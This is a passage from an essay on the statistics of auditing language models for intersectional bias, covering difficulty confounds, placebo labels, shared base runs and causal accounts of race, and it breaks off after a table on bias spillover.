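The correlation between the errors for the Black patient and those for the low-income patient uses only two of the four columns, so the column for a patient with both labels could contain almost anything. For example, at the error rates above, a model might miss the same 10 of 100 questions in every version. Each label alone would then cause five more errors, either on the same five questions for both labels or on different ones.

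| How the model responds to both labels | Same five questions (phi = 1) | Different questions (phi = 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| It errs wherever either label alone causes an error | 15% | 20% |
| It ignores one of the labels | 15% | 15% |
| It errs wherever either label does, and on ten more questions | 25% | 30% |

The additive prediction is 20% throughout. The combined error rate can be above or below that whether phi is 1 or 0.61.

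The first row shows perhaps the simplest assumption. If both labels disrupt the same five questions, a patient with both labels fares no worse than a patient with one, because the model can miss each question only once. Under this assumption, greater overlap means less compounding, contrary to the common reading and to how Ji and colleagues interpret their strong positive correlations.

In the last row, the model misses questions that neither label disrupts alone. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen without any special response to the combination. Suppose a model answers a question by rounding an underlying score of 2.2 to the nearest whole number, and each label adds 0.2 to that score. With one label the score is 2.4 and the answer is still 2, but with both it is 2.6 and the answer becomes 3.

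A choice between right and wrong options has a similar threshold. An auditor could therefore find compounding in the error rates even though the effects on the model's underlying preferences only add up. The patient with both labels still gets more wrong answers, so the harm is real, but the result would not show that the model had learned anything specific about poor Black people.

### Crenshaw and the sum of the parts

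The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the word *intersectionality*. In *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), she criticized antidiscrimination law, feminist theory and antiracist politics for treating race and gender as mutually exclusive categories. In one court case she discussed, five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs based on seniority. The court refused to let them combine race and sex discrimination in one claim. It saw no sex discrimination because the company had hired women for years, but those women were white.

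An auditor can make the same mistake by comparing error rates between all women and all men, and between all Black and all white patients. Neither comparison shows the error rate for Black women. Crenshaw went further, arguing that the experience of Black women is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism".

Rahul and colleagues take the word "sum" literally and argue that many audits of language models use a weaker test, reporting an intersectional bias when people with two labels fare worse than people with either label alone. In the example above, any combined error rate over 15% would meet that standard, including the 20% expected from simple addition.

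Their own illustration uses two outcomes. A model might rate a Hindu woman 3 points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim man 4 points higher than the Hindu man on depression. If the effects add, the model would rate a Muslim woman 3 points higher on anxiety and 4 points higher on depression. By Pythagoras's theorem, she is then 5 points from the Hindu man, further than either label alone would put her, even though the labels don't interact.

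Even a proper comparison with the sum covers only part of Crenshaw's idea. Crenshaw wrote about how institutions treat people. Rahul and colleagues and Boufaied and colleagues both acknowledge that a departure from the sum in a model's answers is much narrower than that.

### Audits that combine labels without testing the sum

Some of the labels in Levartovsky and colleagues' gastroenterology study combine two or more characteristics. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for Black unhoused patients as for patients with no label, and 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women. But unhoused patients of every race were more likely to get a referral, so housing may account for most or all of the increase for Black unhoused patients. The researchers acknowledge that they might have found other patterns with a full factorial design, which includes every combination of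 the characteristics.

*Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities* (Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) came closer to such a design. Its benchmark, WinoIdentity, has 245,700 prompts that combine 25 labels with masculine and feminine pronouns. A model reads a sentence about two workers, such as a physician and a nurse, and must decide which one a pronoun refers to. The researchers measured confidence as the probability of the right occupation minus the probability of the wrong one. Across five models, average confidence differed by as much as 0.40 between the best and worst subgroups.

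One of the models, Mistral, had an average confidence of −0.065 when "she" or "her" referred to a mechanic, so it leaned slightly towards the wrong worker. Confidence fell to −0.11 when the mechanic was transgender and to −0.24 when the mechanic was gay. Khan and colleagues describe this as double disadvantage.

To tell whether the combined effect exceeds the sum of the two separate effects, we would need to know how much the word "gay" lowers the model's confidence about a male mechanic. If that drop is also about 0.175, the two effects add. Comparing the best subgroup with the worst doesn't show whether they do. Confidence also fell when the researchers added labels such as "White" and "cisgender", so some of the drop may come from mentioning any identity.

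Gupta, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding Disadvantage*, claim that the effects of students' characteristics compound non-additively, to more than their sum. They had four models explain mathematics and science problems to students with different backgrounds, and estimated the school grade needed to read each explanation. The gap between the most privileged and most marginalized profiles reached 2.55 grade levels. They infer compounding because this gap is larger than any single characteristic predicts.

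But a gap across several characteristics should be larger than the gap for any one of them even if the effects only add. Four separate gaps of 0.64 grade levels would also produce a total of about 2.55. In another experiment, the variance in grade level rose from 3.77 to 5.31 as the researchers added characteristics to the profiles, but independent additive effects would raise it too. The audit is good evidence that disadvantages accumulate, but it doesn't establish that they compound. Rahul and colleagues list it, along with Testoni and Calixto's, among the audits that use the weaker standard.

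A test of compounding needs four versions of each item, for example one with no label, one with gender alone, one with race alone and one with both. Zhang and colleagues' benchmark includes only two of these, such as an item about a woman and the same item about a Black woman. The added label did affect scores in a check on five models. Adding "Black" to questions about choosing the less biased option raised the average F1 score by 0.102, whereas adding "standing" in the same position lowered it by 0.008.

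### Audits that test the sum

Rahul and colleagues created 10,000 descriptions of fictional Indian people, each with a gender identity, age, sexual orientation, social class, religion and caste. They had 14 models rate every person on 82 items from questionnaires about personality, anxiety and depression. They then used a regression with no interaction terms to predict the average ratings for 738 pairs of labels, and tested how far the actual averages were from the predictions.

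In the 13 open models, an average of 22 pairs (3.0%) differed significantly from the sum of the two labels' separate effects. The weaker standard flagged 52 pairs (7.1%), but the additive test also flagged only about nine of these. The weaker standard missed some real interactions because two labels that shift ratings in opposite directions can leave the combination close to the average. On simulated data with no interactions, it flagged 66 pairs per dataset, compared with 0.09 for the additive test.

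The researchers then used the four-version design on the same fictional person, changing "man" to "transgender person", "heterosexual" to "queer", or both. In all 13 open models, the effect of making both changes differed from the sum of their separate effects. Changing a rich Brahmin, at the top of the caste hierarchy, to a poor working-class Dalit, at the bottom, also produced a clear interaction in 12 of the 13 models.

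A departure from the sum of two labels' separate effects need not be harmful. The models rated queer transgender people as more extraverted and less anxious than that sum would predict. In a typical model, the difference in anxiety was 0.28 points on a scale from 0 to 21, and it shrank or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the prompts. Only about half of the flagged pairs, including the strongest, reappeared in a new sample of fictional people. The audit therefore found real interactions, but not a general tendency for people with two marginalized labels to fare worse than the sum would predict.

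Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, found a combined effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They asked eight models to predict how groups of Americans would answer questions from 15 Pew Research Center surveys, and compared the predictions with the real answers. The real groups' views were close to additive. For example, the difference between Black Republicans and the population was roughly the difference for Black Americans plus the difference for Republicans.

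The models didn't combine labels in this way. Rennard and Xypolopoulos measured each model's error for groups with one label, such as Black Americans, and used these errors to predict its error for a group with two labels. The error for a single label was a better match than the sum of both errors in 75–82% of comparisons. These percentages are high partly because the method uses whichever label fits better. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 78%. They estimate that it would have been 40% if the model had added the labels perfectly and 84% if it had always ignored one.

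The models were most likely to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real opinions. Telling a model to consider both identities didn't help. Predicting survey answers is a different task from diagnosing a patient, so the result may not carry over to medicine. If it did, the error rate for a low-income Black patient in the earlier example would be 15%, not the additive prediction of 20%. An auditor would find no compounding, but only because the model had ignored one of the patient's two identities.

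## Why can errors be correlated when no group is treated differently?

A model tends to miss hard questions whichever group the patient belongs to. This alone can produce a strong correlation between two groups' errors.

Suppose 80 of an auditor's 100 questions are easy, and the model misses each of them 5% of the time. The other 20 are hard, and it misses each of them 80% of the time. These rates are the same for every label. Within each kind of question, a mistake about the Black patient also makes a mistake about the low-income patient no more likely. The auditor should expect these results:

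| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong under each label | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong under both labels | 0.2 | 12.8 | 13 |
| Wrong under only one label | 7.6 | 6.4 | 14 |
| Phi | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |

The error rate is 20% under each label, so independent errors would coincide on an average of 4 of the 100 questions. Here they coincide on 13, nearly all of them hard. The covariance is 0.13 − 0.04 = 0.09, and dividing it by the variance, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a phi of 0.56, although neither label has any effect.

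If the labels have no effect and the runs are independent, the covariance equals the variance of the questions' error probabilities. The error probability is 15 points below the average of 20% for easy questions and 60 points above it for hard ones, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.09. Phi is therefore zero only if the model is equally likely to get every question wrong. A model that ignores the label and always answers the same question in the same way has a phi of 1. Zero is the right chance level for unrelated errors, but errors can be related even when the model treats every group the same.

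Differences in question difficulty can even hide a negative correlation between the groups' errors. The example with 12 joint errors and a phi of 0.50 fits the same mix of easy and hard questions. Suppose all 12 joint errors are on hard questions and, under each label alone, the model misses 4 other hard questions and 4 easy ones. Within each kind of question, the errors then overlap as little as the error rates allow. Phi is −0.25 for the hard questions and −0.05 for the easy ones, even though it is 0.50 overall.

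### How much does difficulty matter in practice?

Models that share no demographic label, and often no developer, still tend to fail on the same questions. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers to neutral multiple-choice questions was between 0.40 and 0.52. The correlation should usually be higher when one model answers the same questions twice.

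*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) used Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity. Across questions, two models' average errors had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 when the researchers limited the influence of extreme quantities. When they instead measured each answer against the average for its question and run, the remaining errors had correlations between −0.01 and 0.03.

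They also flagged 5.5% of the questions as having a possibly wrong answer key. This was not the main source of their correlation, but it could matter in an audit, because a wrong key marks a correct answer as an error under every label. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong and the model answers all of those questions correctly. If its errors on the remaining questions occur at a rate of 10% and are unrelated across labels, phi is 0.31.

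### Sensitivity to wording

A question can also be fragile, meaning that the model gets it right as first worded but tends to miss it after almost any edit. This possibility weakens what looked like the strongest evidence of a shared problem, where two labels each made a model miss 10 of 90 questions and eight of those questions were the same. Twelve or thirteen fragile questions would produce the same result if each had an 80% chance of failing after any edit. In that case, adding an irrelevant detail, such as that the patient wore a blue shirt, would cause as many errors as adding "Black".

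Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested how much of the apparent effect of demographic edits comes from this sensitivity. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When another model reworded one sentence of each question without changing its meaning, DeepSeek changed 14.1% of its answers. The difference between the two rates could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter version changed 7.4% of its answers after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording. Chance is a less likely explanation for that difference (*p* = 0.04), so gender may have a small effect on the larger model's answers.

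A larger edit can change more of a model's answers. When Llama 3.1 8B judged whether patients could look after themselves at home, rewording 5% of the text changed 6% of its answers, and rewording 60% changed 14%. Yang and colleagues therefore matched each paraphrase to the demographic edit by the share of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) changed. If they couldn't get a close match in 50 attempts, they used the closest paraphrase that changed fewer tokens. As a simpler baseline, they put a fixed sentence before the original text, such as one about a family member coming to the appointment.

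Yang and colleagues used both baselines to recheck MedPerturb, an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patients. Each edit swapped the patient's gender, removed it, or made the writing hesitant or colorful. They measured the changes in five ways, including the share of answers that changed and the phi coefficient between answers before and after the edit. (An audit across groups computes phi between errors instead.) For each measure, they tested whether the edit had a larger effect than its matched paraphrase. Five of the 120 tests were significant after a Bonferroni correction. All five involved colorful writing and the smaller model, so none involved gender.

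Low statistical power could explain some of these null results. In simulations based on the same data, phi rarely detected effects that measures based on the model's answer probabilities detected easily. For one question, the smaller model answered yes for 99 of the 100 patients, which left almost no variation for phi to measure. But the more sensitive measures found no gender effect either.

Yang and colleagues also repeated Q-Pain, a study of racial bias in pain treatment, using its original model, GPT-2 Large (2019). They compared eight combinations of race and gender in pairs across 50 cases. Five of the 28 comparisons showed a significant difference in the probability that the model would deny treatment. Four of the five had a matching paraphrase effect that was also significant, and all five had a matching effect from the fixed sentence.

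This is good evidence that GPT-2 reacts to almost any edit, but it doesn't rule out a demographic effect. Two effects can both be significant and still differ in size or direction. Three of the five differences were between Asian men and another group, with the model denying treatment to Asian men more often. There is no obvious reason for random rewording to affect Asian men in particular. A follow-up test found no disadvantage for Asian men relative to white men beyond the paraphrase effect, but it didn't cover those three comparisons.

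The same problem affects their recheck of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions about people. The baseline was a white man of 60. Describing the person as Black instead raised Llama 3.1 70B's log-odds of a yes by an average of 1.00, and the other three racial labels raised them by 0.69 to 0.89. None of the 14 demographic contrasts had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase, but the tests ignored direction. Paraphrases could change the answers just as much while moving half towards yes and half towards no, whereas all four racial labels raised the average log-odds of a yes.

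When Yang and colleagues tested direction, they found a clear bias. They gave 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses to Qwen3-32B, and making the person female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. The model changed its answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, because it was usually too confident for a shift of 0.5 to alter the answer. A comparison of right and wrong answers would have missed most of this effect.

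### Random variation between runs

A model may also change its answer when the text stays the same. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases, from triage to prescription. Two runs of the same case led to different decisions 8.7% of the time. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Turning off random sampling removed the disagreement in three of the four models the researchers ran on their own machines, but a model hosted by a provider still varied.

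This independent variation weakens the correlation between two labels. In the example with easy and hard questions, phi is 0.56 instead of 1 because the model doesn't miss the same questions every time. If the auditor runs each version five times and takes the majority answer, the model gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, and phi rises to 0.92. An auditor who repeats the runs to get a more reliable result will find a higher correlation even though there is still no demographic effect.

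Repeated runs help reveal small label effects. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that the expected share of changed decisions equals the share due to random variation plus the square of the label's effect. If a label raises a patient's chance of admission from 50% to 60%, decisions with and without the label will differ 50% of the time, compared with 49% from random variation alone. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a label has no effect just because decisions change no more often than random variation would produce.

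Repeated runs also can't detect sensitivity to wording, because the text doesn't change between them. Yang and colleagues ran the MedPerturb cases ten times each and found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded random variation. Only two of the 14 were significantly larger than the effect of a paraphrase. Part of the drop from 14 to two may come from the test, since the two comparisons used different statistics.

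### What the base version removes

The simplest way to control for difficulty is to keep only the questions that the model gets right with no label. In the example, one run without labels would leave 76 easy questions and 4 hard ones that the model got right by chance. Phi across these 80 questions is 0.33, so the control removes less than half of the original 0.56.

Keeping only questions that the model gets right in three separate base runs lowers phi to 0.03. But this removes nearly all the hard questions, where a label may matter most. It also keeps fragile questions, which the model gets right every time in their original wording but wrong after any edit.

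### Placebo labels

An auditor can measure both difficulty and fragility with a *placebo label*, a word or phrase with no demographic meaning. It should be about as long as the demographic label and go in the same place. The auditor then checks whether the errors for the Black and low-income patients are more closely correlated with each other than with the errors under the placebo.

The table shows this for the same 100 questions. In the second and third rows, each label makes the model fail five easy questions every time, and the placebo has no effect.

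| Effect of the two labels | Phi, "Black" and "low-income" | Phi, either label and the placebo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Both disrupt the same five questions | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Each disrupts a different five | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Phi is positive in every row, even when the labels disrupt entirely different questions. Only the comparison with the placebo distinguishes the three cases. The auditor can test the difference with the bootstrap described earlier.

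Aljohani and colleagues did not include a placebo in their triage audit. Each labelled case had an extra line headed "Additional Patient Context", which the base version lacked, so the line itself may have caused some of the changes in answers. The label "Language: English" is close to a placebo, since most readers would assume that a patient spoke English unless told otherwise. Adding it changed 19.0% of the original Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the same share as adding that the patient was Black.

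Bellibatlu and colleagues' test avoids this problem by giving every version the same fields and number of words. Its three controls are a repeat of the same text, a sham attribute and a rare word. Comparing all three could show whether a label matters because of its meaning, because it is an extra detail or because the word is unusual.

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank applicants whose files were identical except for a name that suggested their race. The models tied every such group. They also tied every group that differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties on race do not necessarily show that the models recognized a test for racial bias and concealed a preference. In a separate comparison of files of varying quality, being listed first raised an applicant by 0.11 places,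 at least as much as the largest racial effect the researchers measured.

They also checked that their audit could detect a bias. When they altered the triage rankings to create a gap of 0.50 places between groups, their method recovered 0.48, but it couldn't reliably detect planted gaps of 0.10 or less. A placebo test for correlated errors needs a similar check, because with too few questions it would find no difference even between labels that do disrupt the same questions.

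### A demographic effect that survives

Zhang and colleagues checked their benchmark of combined labels with a matched placebo. In a task where a model chooses the least biased of several options, they inserted "White", "Black" or the placebo "standing" at the same point in the same items and measured the change in F1 score.

| Model | "White" | "Black" | "standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Chat | +0.0647 | +0.1741 | −0.0197 |
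| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | +0.0344 | +0.1184 | −0.0059 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.0159 | +0.2012 | −0.0362 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.0109 | +0.0155 | +0.0218 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.0023 | +0.0006 | +0.0007 |
| Mean | +0.0247 | +0.1020 | −0.0079 |

For the two DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini, "Black" had a much larger effect than the placebo word "standing", so sensitivity to any added word is an unlikely explanation. The two Qwen models did not show this pattern. For Qwen3-235B, the placebo changed the score more than either racial label did.

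The case for "White" is weaker. Its average effect is 0.033 higher than that of the placebo, "standing", but the placebo's effect varied by almost 0.06 between models. Zhang and colleagues call this a limited control, and a single placebo word can't show how much the choice of word matters. Several neutral words would give a range to compare the racial labels with.

The effect of "Black" is also an improvement, since the models became better at choosing the less biased option. The change in average score doesn't show whether "Black" and "White" affected the same items. To find out, the researchers could compare the items whose answers changed under each racial label with those that changed under "standing".

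### Two names for one group

A placebo label shows how high the correlation is when one of the labels means nothing. Near-synonyms, such as "Black" and "African American" in the audit by Ji and colleagues, should have about the highest correlation an auditor can expect.

Suppose phi is 0.60 for "Black" and "African American", 0.58 for "Black" and "low-income", and 0.45 for "Black" and a placebo. The 0.58 is almost as high as the correlation between two names for one group, though it might look moderate by itself. If the placebo's phi were also 0.58, the result for "Black" and "low-income" would be evidence only of difficulty and general sensitivity to wording.

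"Black" and "African American" aren't perfect synonyms, since a patient from Nigeria may be Black but not African American, and the names also differ in length and tone. Two labels with different meanings could also have a higher correlation than this pair by chance. An auditor should therefore test several pairs of near-synonyms, such as "Native American" and "Indigenous", before treating their correlation as an upper limit.

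### Estimating the difficulty of each item

The auditor can also model difficulty directly. They estimate how likely the model is to miss each question, adjust for any label that raises the overall error rate, and subtract this prediction from the actual result (1 for wrong, 0 for right) to get a residual. The correlation between two labels' residuals is the part that difficulty doesn't explain. In the example, the predictions are 0.05 for easy questions and 0.80 for hard ones, and the residuals have zero correlation.

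Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, adjusted correlations between models for question difficulty, using data from the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had studied. They used *item response theory*, which psychologists developed for exams and which predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Most of the correlation disappeared after the adjustment, and some strongly positive values became slightly negative.

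But their second experiment shows how this control can remove too much of the correlation. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlations became indistinguishable from noise, even though these models probably have a lot in common. With no other models for comparison, the method treated any question that all of OpenAI's models missed as hard. The correlations reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies.

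An audit across groups is especially prone to this problem because all the answers come from one model. Suppose the model fails a question whenever the patient belongs to any disadvantaged group, and all 20 labels describe such groups. The method would attribute these failures to the question's difficulty, so the results would not show the shared demographic effect. The auditor can avoid this by estimating difficulty only from the base and placebo versions.

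Using other models to estimate difficulty is less reliable. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* estimates a question's difficulty from the share of the other models that get it right, which gives only four possible levels when there are three other models. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) points out that a single model's errors reflect its own weaknesses as well as the difficulty of the question. If one model is unusually bad at drug doses, it will miss those questions for every patient, but they won't look hard based on the other models' answers.

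Estimating difficulty as the average result over all *k* labels can also create a negative correlation. Differences from an average always add up to zero, so unrelated errors have an expected correlation of −1 ÷ (*k* − 1), as when groups compete for one place. This correlation is only about −0.05 for 20 labels, but it is −1 for two.

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible model of the questions can explain away any correlation. An auditor therefore has to decide in advance what counts as difficulty. If a model does worse for every patient on questions about expensive drugs, the auditor can reasonably remove that effect. But a method that also adjusts for how each drug question interacts with poverty could remove the bias the auditor is looking for.

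### When both labels share a base run

Subtracting the base result from each labelled result also removes difficulty, but it creates a false correlation if both subtractions use the same base run. Let *B*, *L* and *U* be a question's results when the patient is labelled Black, labelled low-income, or not labelled. If the labels have no effect, each result is the question's difficulty plus independent random variation with variance *v*.

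Difficulty cancels out of both *B* − *U* and *L* − *U*. Each difference contains two random terms, so its variance is 2*v*. The only random term they share is *U*, so their covariance is *v*:

correlation = *v* ÷ 2*v* = 0.5

If the model happens to miss an easy question in the base run, both labels will seem to have corrected it, because both are compared with that same run. In the example with easy and hard questions, the average variance is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.07, and the correlation between the two differences is 0.07 ÷ 0.14 = 0.5. Subtracting the base run therefore removes all the effect of question difficulty but lowers the correlation only from 0.56 to 0.50.

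Averaging over extra runs of the base version alone reduces the false correlation. With one run for each label and *n* runs of the base version, the false correlation is 1 ÷ (*n* + 1), or 0.17 for five base runs and 0.09 for ten. Averaging over five runs of all three versions doesn't reduce it, because the three variances shrink by the same factor and their ratio stays the same.

A better solution is to give each label its own base run. The two differences are then *B* − *U*₁ and *L* − *U*₂, which share no random term, so their expected correlation is zero. An audit with 20 labels needs 20 base runs. If the model always gives the same answer to the same text, repeating the base run would produce the same result, so the auditor needs different neutral wordings of the base version, as with ranked lists.

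If the data already exist and there is only one base run, the auditor can estimate the false correlation by shuffling. *Fisher-Rao Distance Detects Shifts in Kinematic Profiles under Cognitive Load* (2026) used this method when testing whether a person's baseline predicted how much their movements changed when they had to think hard. The change was itself calculated from the baseline, so the researchers pooled each person's measurements from both conditions, split them at random into two new sets and recalculated the correlation. The auditor can likewise shuffle each question's three results among "Black", "low-income" and no label. The shuffled correlations will center on 0.5, and only a value well above that would suggest the labels have a shared effect.

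A shared base run also makes average effects look more certain than they are. *Shared Control Individuals in Health Policy Evaluations* (2023) corrected for this in a study of medical cannabis laws, where 12 analyses shared some comparison patients, and the correction widened the confidence intervals. An auditor who averages the effects of 20 labels needs the same correction, because one unusually good base run would make all 20 look harmful.

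## Can correlated errors show a common cause of bias?

If adding "Black" to a question changes a model's answers more than placebo labels do, an auditor can conclude that the label probably caused the change. But a correlation between the model's errors for "Black" and "low-income" can't show that the two labels change answers through the same mechanism, because several different mechanisms would produce the same correlation.

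### Three explanations for the same errors

Take the earlier case where "Black" and "low-income" each make a model miss 10 questions, eight of which are the same. Suppose that all eight ask which painkiller to prescribe, and that the right answer is an expensive one. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **One shared association.** The model links both labels with patients who can't afford treatment, so it chooses a cheaper drug.
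- **Two separate associations.** The model links "low-income" with cost, but it links "Black" with the false belief that Black patients feel less pain. Either association leads it to a weaker, cheaper drug.
- **No association.** The questions are fragile, and almost any added word changes the answer.

A placebo label can test the third explanation, but it can't distinguish between the first two. Checking whether the wrong answers match doesn't distinguish them either, because both associations lead to the same drug.

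The auditor can separate them by stating in every version that the patient's insurance covers any treatment. The table is based on the assumption that the two errors specific to each label are unrelated to cost.

| | Errors, "Black" | Errors, "low-income" |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sentence about insurance | 10 | 10 |
| After it, if both labels work through cost | 2 | 2 |
| After it, if only "low-income" works through cost | 10 | 2 |
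| After it, if the questions are fragile | About 10 | About 10 |

The new sentence is itself an edit, so it needs its own placebo. It also tests only one suspected mechanism, so if neither number falls, the two labels may still share an association unrelated to money.

A common cause can also produce a low or negative correlation. In the triage audit by Aljohani and colleagues, mentions of a safe home and mentions of safety concerns changed the trained model's answers mostly in opposite directions. Both effects plausibly come from the weight the model gives to a child's safety. An auditor who looked for common causes only among positively correlated labels would miss this one.

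### What does a label swap change?

In the best-known swap experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés with stereotypically Black or white names. Résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, describes how they chose the names from birth records and then checked them with a survey. They left out Maurice and Jerome, which are disproportionately African American names, because survey respondents did not perceive them that way. The experiment was about race, so a name was useful only if employers would infer something about race from it.

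A label in a prompt works in much the same way, except that it doesn't describe a real applicant or patient. The auditor changes a word and draws a conclusion about how the model treats a group. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the word stands for, and researchers have argued for decades about whether race can be a cause at all.

The statistician Paul Holland summarized the difficulty in 1986 as "no causation without manipulation." An experimenter can assign a drug at random but not a race. It is also unclear what the experimenter would hold constant, since a person who had been another race from birth might have had a different neighborhood, school and job.

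*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) avoids this problem by studying the *perception* of race instead of race itself. Greiner and Rubin define the treatment as beginning when the person making the decision perceives the trait. This suits a prompt well, because the model has no information about the patient beyond the text, and the moment of perception is the label's position in it. Most current language models process each word using only the words before it, so a label in the first sentence can affect how the model processes the whole case, but a label at the end can't affect how it processed the earlier symptoms. An auditor should therefore put both labels in the same place before comparing the errors under them.

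According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view in research on causal inference now focuses on perceived race, and researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discrimination. Weinberger objects that this view depends too much on who perceived what and when. For example, in a study of callbacks, we don't need to know how many people were on the hiring committee to tell whether the employer discriminated.

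### When one label implies the other

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, instead treat race as a bundle of elements, some of which a researcher can manipulate even though nobody can manipulate the whole. Wasow (2015), in *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox*, quotes the news site's examples of these elements, which are skin color, neighborhood, language and socioeconomic status.

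If socioeconomic status is one component of race, the labels "Black" and "low-income" overlap in meaning, which matters for an audit that compares them. A model might assume that a Black patient is poor and then make the same errors that it makes for any poor patient. The errors for the two groups would then be correlated even if the model had no separate bias about race in these questions.

The economist Rose (2023) recommends measuring the racial "first stage", which is the difference in social identity that a cue conveys. An auditor could do this by asking the model to estimate the patient's income with and without the word "Black". If the estimate is lower with the word, the auditor could then state the income in the medical question. Suppose the label "Black" causes 10 errors by itself, "middle-income" causes one, and "Black, middle-income" causes three. Stating the income reduced the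 effect of "Black" from 10 errors to about two, so most of the effect probably came from an assumption about income. A lower estimate alone would be weaker evidence, since a model may not use the same assumption when it answers a medical question.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecked because the object was crimson and that it pecked because the object was red. But a crimson object can't be changed from red to blue and stay crimson, so it makes no sense to treat the color and the shade as two independent causes.

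On one theory that Mossé and colleagues discuss, a person's race consists partly of a social position that includes employment, insurance and housing conditions. If that theory is right, "Black" and "unemployed" are not fully distinct labels, so an overlap in their errors may not show that two separate biases have a common cause. Mossé and colleagues propose to keep race and its components in separate causal models, linked by an explicit statement of which components make up which race. A name swap then measures the effect of race only if changing the name has the same effect as changing race under that statement. An auditor therefore needs to decide which labels count as part of race before treating an overlap in errors as evidence of two related biases.

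### Kohler-Hausmann's objection and Weinberger's reply

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the approach of measuring a "treatment effect of race", mainly because calling an action "discrimination" evaluates it as well as describing it. Identifying discrimination therefore requires an account of what the racial categories are and a moral theory of what is fair, and a causal comparison provides neither.

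In her example, as Weinberger retells it, Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist who tested only the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss that the cape matters only as a mark of rank.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, apply a similar objection to algorithms. In their example, a lender's system rejects an applicant called Nora, and someone explains that she would have got the loan if she had not been Latina. This explanation assumes a version of Nora who differs only in race. They doubt that the idea of such a person is coherent, and argue that anyone who uses the comparison should state which other facts about Nora stay the same and why.

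On this view, a changed answer does not by itself show that a model discriminated. In the earlier hypertension question, for example, a model that changed its prescription for a Black patient may have been following a guideline. Whether that is bias depends on what role race should have in prescribing, and testing more swaps cannot settle that question.

Weinberger accepts much of this but thinks the swap is still useful. Giving a commoner a cape and stick is a good test of whether pedestrians treat people differently according to rank, though it won't explain why Royals rank above everyone else. Weinberger calls this *signal manipulation*. The experimenter changes the signal to what it would have been if the category had been different, while the category stays the same. Similarly, a dealer could measure the value of authenticity by listing a genuine painting as a forgery and seeing how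 much less buyers offer.

Labels in a prompt therefore have to meet two conditions. First, the signal has to track the category outside the experiment, which some signals do better than others. A table in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) shows that about 90% of people with the surname Washington are Black, compared with 75% of those named Jefferson. Second, if the model is responding to the category, different signals of it should have similar effects. The evidence on this is mixed. In the study of demographic cues described earlier, two sets of names had almost the same effects, but different kinds of cue agreed much less.

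Weinberger's account supports the claim that a racial signal changed the answer. It doesn't explain how the signal did so, and therefore can't show whether "Black" and "low-income" affect answers through the same mechanism.

### Reducing one bias to see if another falls

A more direct test is to intervene on the model. If two biases have a common cause, weakening that cause should reduce both. Researchers use the word *spillover* for a change in one bias caused by an intervention aimed at another.

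Cheng, Ge and Liu ran the first systematic experiments of this kind in 2022. In one, they trained a program to detect toxic comments on a public dataset of 403,957 comments. They then retrained it with limits on how far its error rates for men and women could differ from its overall rates, and did the same separately for race and religion. They measured bias as described earlier, by adding up how far each group's error rates were from the overall rates, so lower values mean less bias.

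| Program | Gender bias | Race bias | Religion bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.36 | 65.98 | 41.16 |
| Retrained on gender | 5.53 | 47.79 | 26.54 |
| Retrained on race | 7.78 | 39.58 | 34.95 |
| Retrained on religion | 11.26 | 66.53 | 26.41 |

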